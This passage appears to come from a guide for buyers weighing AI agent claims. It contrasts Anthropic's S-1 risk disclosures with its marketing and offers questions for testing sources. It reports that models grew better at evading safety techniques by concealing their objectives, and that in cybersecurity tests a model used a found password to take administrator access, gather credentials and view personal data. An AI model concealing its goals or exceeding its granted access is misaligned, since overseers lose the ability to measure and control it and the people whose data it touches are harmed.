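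Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, is useful for this comparison because the company sells agents and describes their risks in the same document. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that risks take up 93 of the filing's 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's. Mills counts 69,800 words in the risk section, over four times as many as in Meta's.

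Some of these warnings concern features that Anthropic also advertises. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents* describes what the company told investors about long-running agents. The table compares this warning and others with Anthropic's launch material for Fable 5.2.

| Feature | What Anthropic tells customers | What Anthropic tells investors |
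|---|---|---|
| Long runs | The model worked on loosely defined engineering tasks for days. | Running alone for days raises the stakes of errors, security flaws and unintended behaviour. |
| Many agents at once | It coordinated hundreds of subagents, sometimes more than a thousand. | Agents could work faster than human reviewers can monitor them. |
| Safeguards | It has strong safeguards against misuse. | Safeguards could fail to prevent misuse. |

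Both columns can be true, because an agent that works for days can do more damage in that time. But a customer who reads just the launch material learns only about the benefit, and may not realise that the same feature creates the risk.

*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well they are aligned "may decline as a result". The company also warned that its models do a growing share of its safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine that work. This matters to buyers who rely on Anthropic's system cards, especially for claims about a model's intentions. A test of whether a bank statement left a test account is less exposed to the problem, because a program can check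 the result.

Reuters' *Anthropic Says Rogue AI Agents Pose Uncertain Legal Risk For Company* (2026) reports that customers and users could bring claims over what agents do, though the legal framework is uncertain. Anthropic told investors that the limits on liability in its contracts may not be "enforceable or adequate". The law is also unsettled on when an agent's action binds the company that deployed it. If a buyer's mail assistant accepts a supplier's price, the buyer may have to honour it. The buyer's lawyers should therefore find out what the agent's seller would pay after a harmful action, and the buyer can require a person to approve anything that looks like a contract.

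Risk factors have their own bias, because lawyers tend to list as many as they can. Listing a risk gives the company legal protection, and including one that never materialises does it little harm. A warning that something "could" happen gives no probability, and Anthropic's 93 pages don't show that its agents are more dangerous than those of a competitor with a shorter list.

Statements about past events are more informative than statements about what could happen. For example, Mills reports that four models were involved in the break-ins during Anthropic's cybersecurity tests. In one incident, a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, collected more credentials, changed system settings and viewed someone's personal information. Anthropic also wrote that it had found no evidence that the models pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks. A reader short of time can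 search a filing for past events and skip most of the passages about possible ones.

Readers disagree about how candid the filing is. Mills calls its risk factors the wildest in the history of public offerings. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic plays down the danger "quite a lot", treats most alignment problems as routine, and tries to sound like a normal company. Both can be right, because Mills compares the filing with other companies' filings and Mowshowitz compares it with how serious he thinks the danger is. Nolan notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%.

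Warnings can also help sell a product, because a company that says its model is powerful enough to be dangerous is also telling customers that it is powerful. Ortutay observes that AI's enormous risk, combined with its potential, is in some ways Anthropic's main selling point, and that the company courts business customers by stressing its concern for safety.

### Why a seller may still be right

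An optimistic forecast can be right even when the forecaster has a financial interest in it. Gartner's 2025 doubts about what models could do are already partly out of date, and a buyer who dismissed every seller's forecast would have missed that progress.

But progress across the field doesn't show that a particular product works. Test scores can rise quickly while a mail assistant still books the wrong meeting. A buyer can consider a seller's forecast when deciding how long a contract to sign or whether to retest in six months, but shouldn't pay now for a feature the seller expects to release next year.

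Sellers also have commercial reasons to be accurate, since customers who can quickly cut their use will do so if an agent disappoints them. PitchBook estimated in June that Anthropic's existing customers were spending about 40% more than a year earlier. That suggests many found the product worth buying again, though spending doesn't measure how much work gets done.

Shareholders can also sue companies that exaggerate. Fleischaker reports that investors filed several AI-washing suits against public companies in 2026, and Corporate Compliance Insights says US authorities treat exaggerated AI claims as an ordinary form of fraud. This pressure is strongest on large companies with public shareholders. It did little for customers of Air AI, which couldn't afford to pay the judgment.

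### Firms that profit from alarm

Security companies, unlike sellers of agents, benefit from frightening figures, which bring them customers, press coverage and invitations to speak. Proofpoint sells protection against the criminal tools it reported, and Brave was developing a competitor to Comet, the Perplexity browser in which it found flaws. Their findings can still be correct. Perplexity changed its product after Brave's report, so both companies agreed there was something to fix despite their opposing interests.

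A result that goes against a source's interest deserves extra weight. PromptArmor benefits from high attack success rates, so the low rate it reports for Gemini 4 Carbon, 2.4%, is more convincing than the same rate from Google would be. Similarly, Anthropic admits that Opus 5.5 is more likely to obey malicious text that a user pastes in, which is credible even without a published rate.

Sellers and security firms can also mislead without publishing a false number. If an agent completes 80% of tasks and its seller tests it on 20, the agent has a 21% chance of scoring at least 90% by luck. If the seller runs five such tests and publishes only the best result, the chance that the published score is at least 90% rises to 68%. Suppose a security firm invents ten attacks that each work 20% of the time, and tries each one five times. The firm has a 45% chance of finding at least one attack that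 succeeds in three or more of its five runs. It could then report a "60% success rate", and only a rerun would show that the attack is much weaker.

### Questions for any source

These questions apply equally to a seller, an analyst and a security firm.

1. **What would the source have published if the result had been different?** A source that publishes every test, including bad ones, deserves more trust than one that chooses. The buyer can ask how many tests the source ran and whether it fixed the method beforehand.
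2. **Has the event happened, or does the source expect it?** "Completed 500 bookings last month" is a claim about the past that someone can check. "Will run your office" is a forecast.
3. **Who paid, and who could see the results before publication?** Anthropic paid for the Trajectory Labs test of Claude Code, for example, but didn't see the scenarios. The payment is a reason to look for favourable choices in the test's design, and the hidden scenarios are a reason to give it some weight.
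4. **Does anyone with the opposite interest agree?** If a seller and a competitor both accept that a flaw existed, the buyer can treat that as settled and concentrate on whether the fix works.
5. **What does the source lose if the claim is false?** A seller risks little with a slogan, more with a statement to investors, and most with a promise to refund the customer.

The last question can give the buyer a number to plan around. Suppose a seller advertises that its assistant handles 95% of mail without help. The buyer can ask for that rate in the contract, with a definition of "handles", a monthly count and a refund if the product falls short. If the seller will sign only for 80%, the buyer should plan staffing around 80% and use the acceptance test to see whether the product does better.
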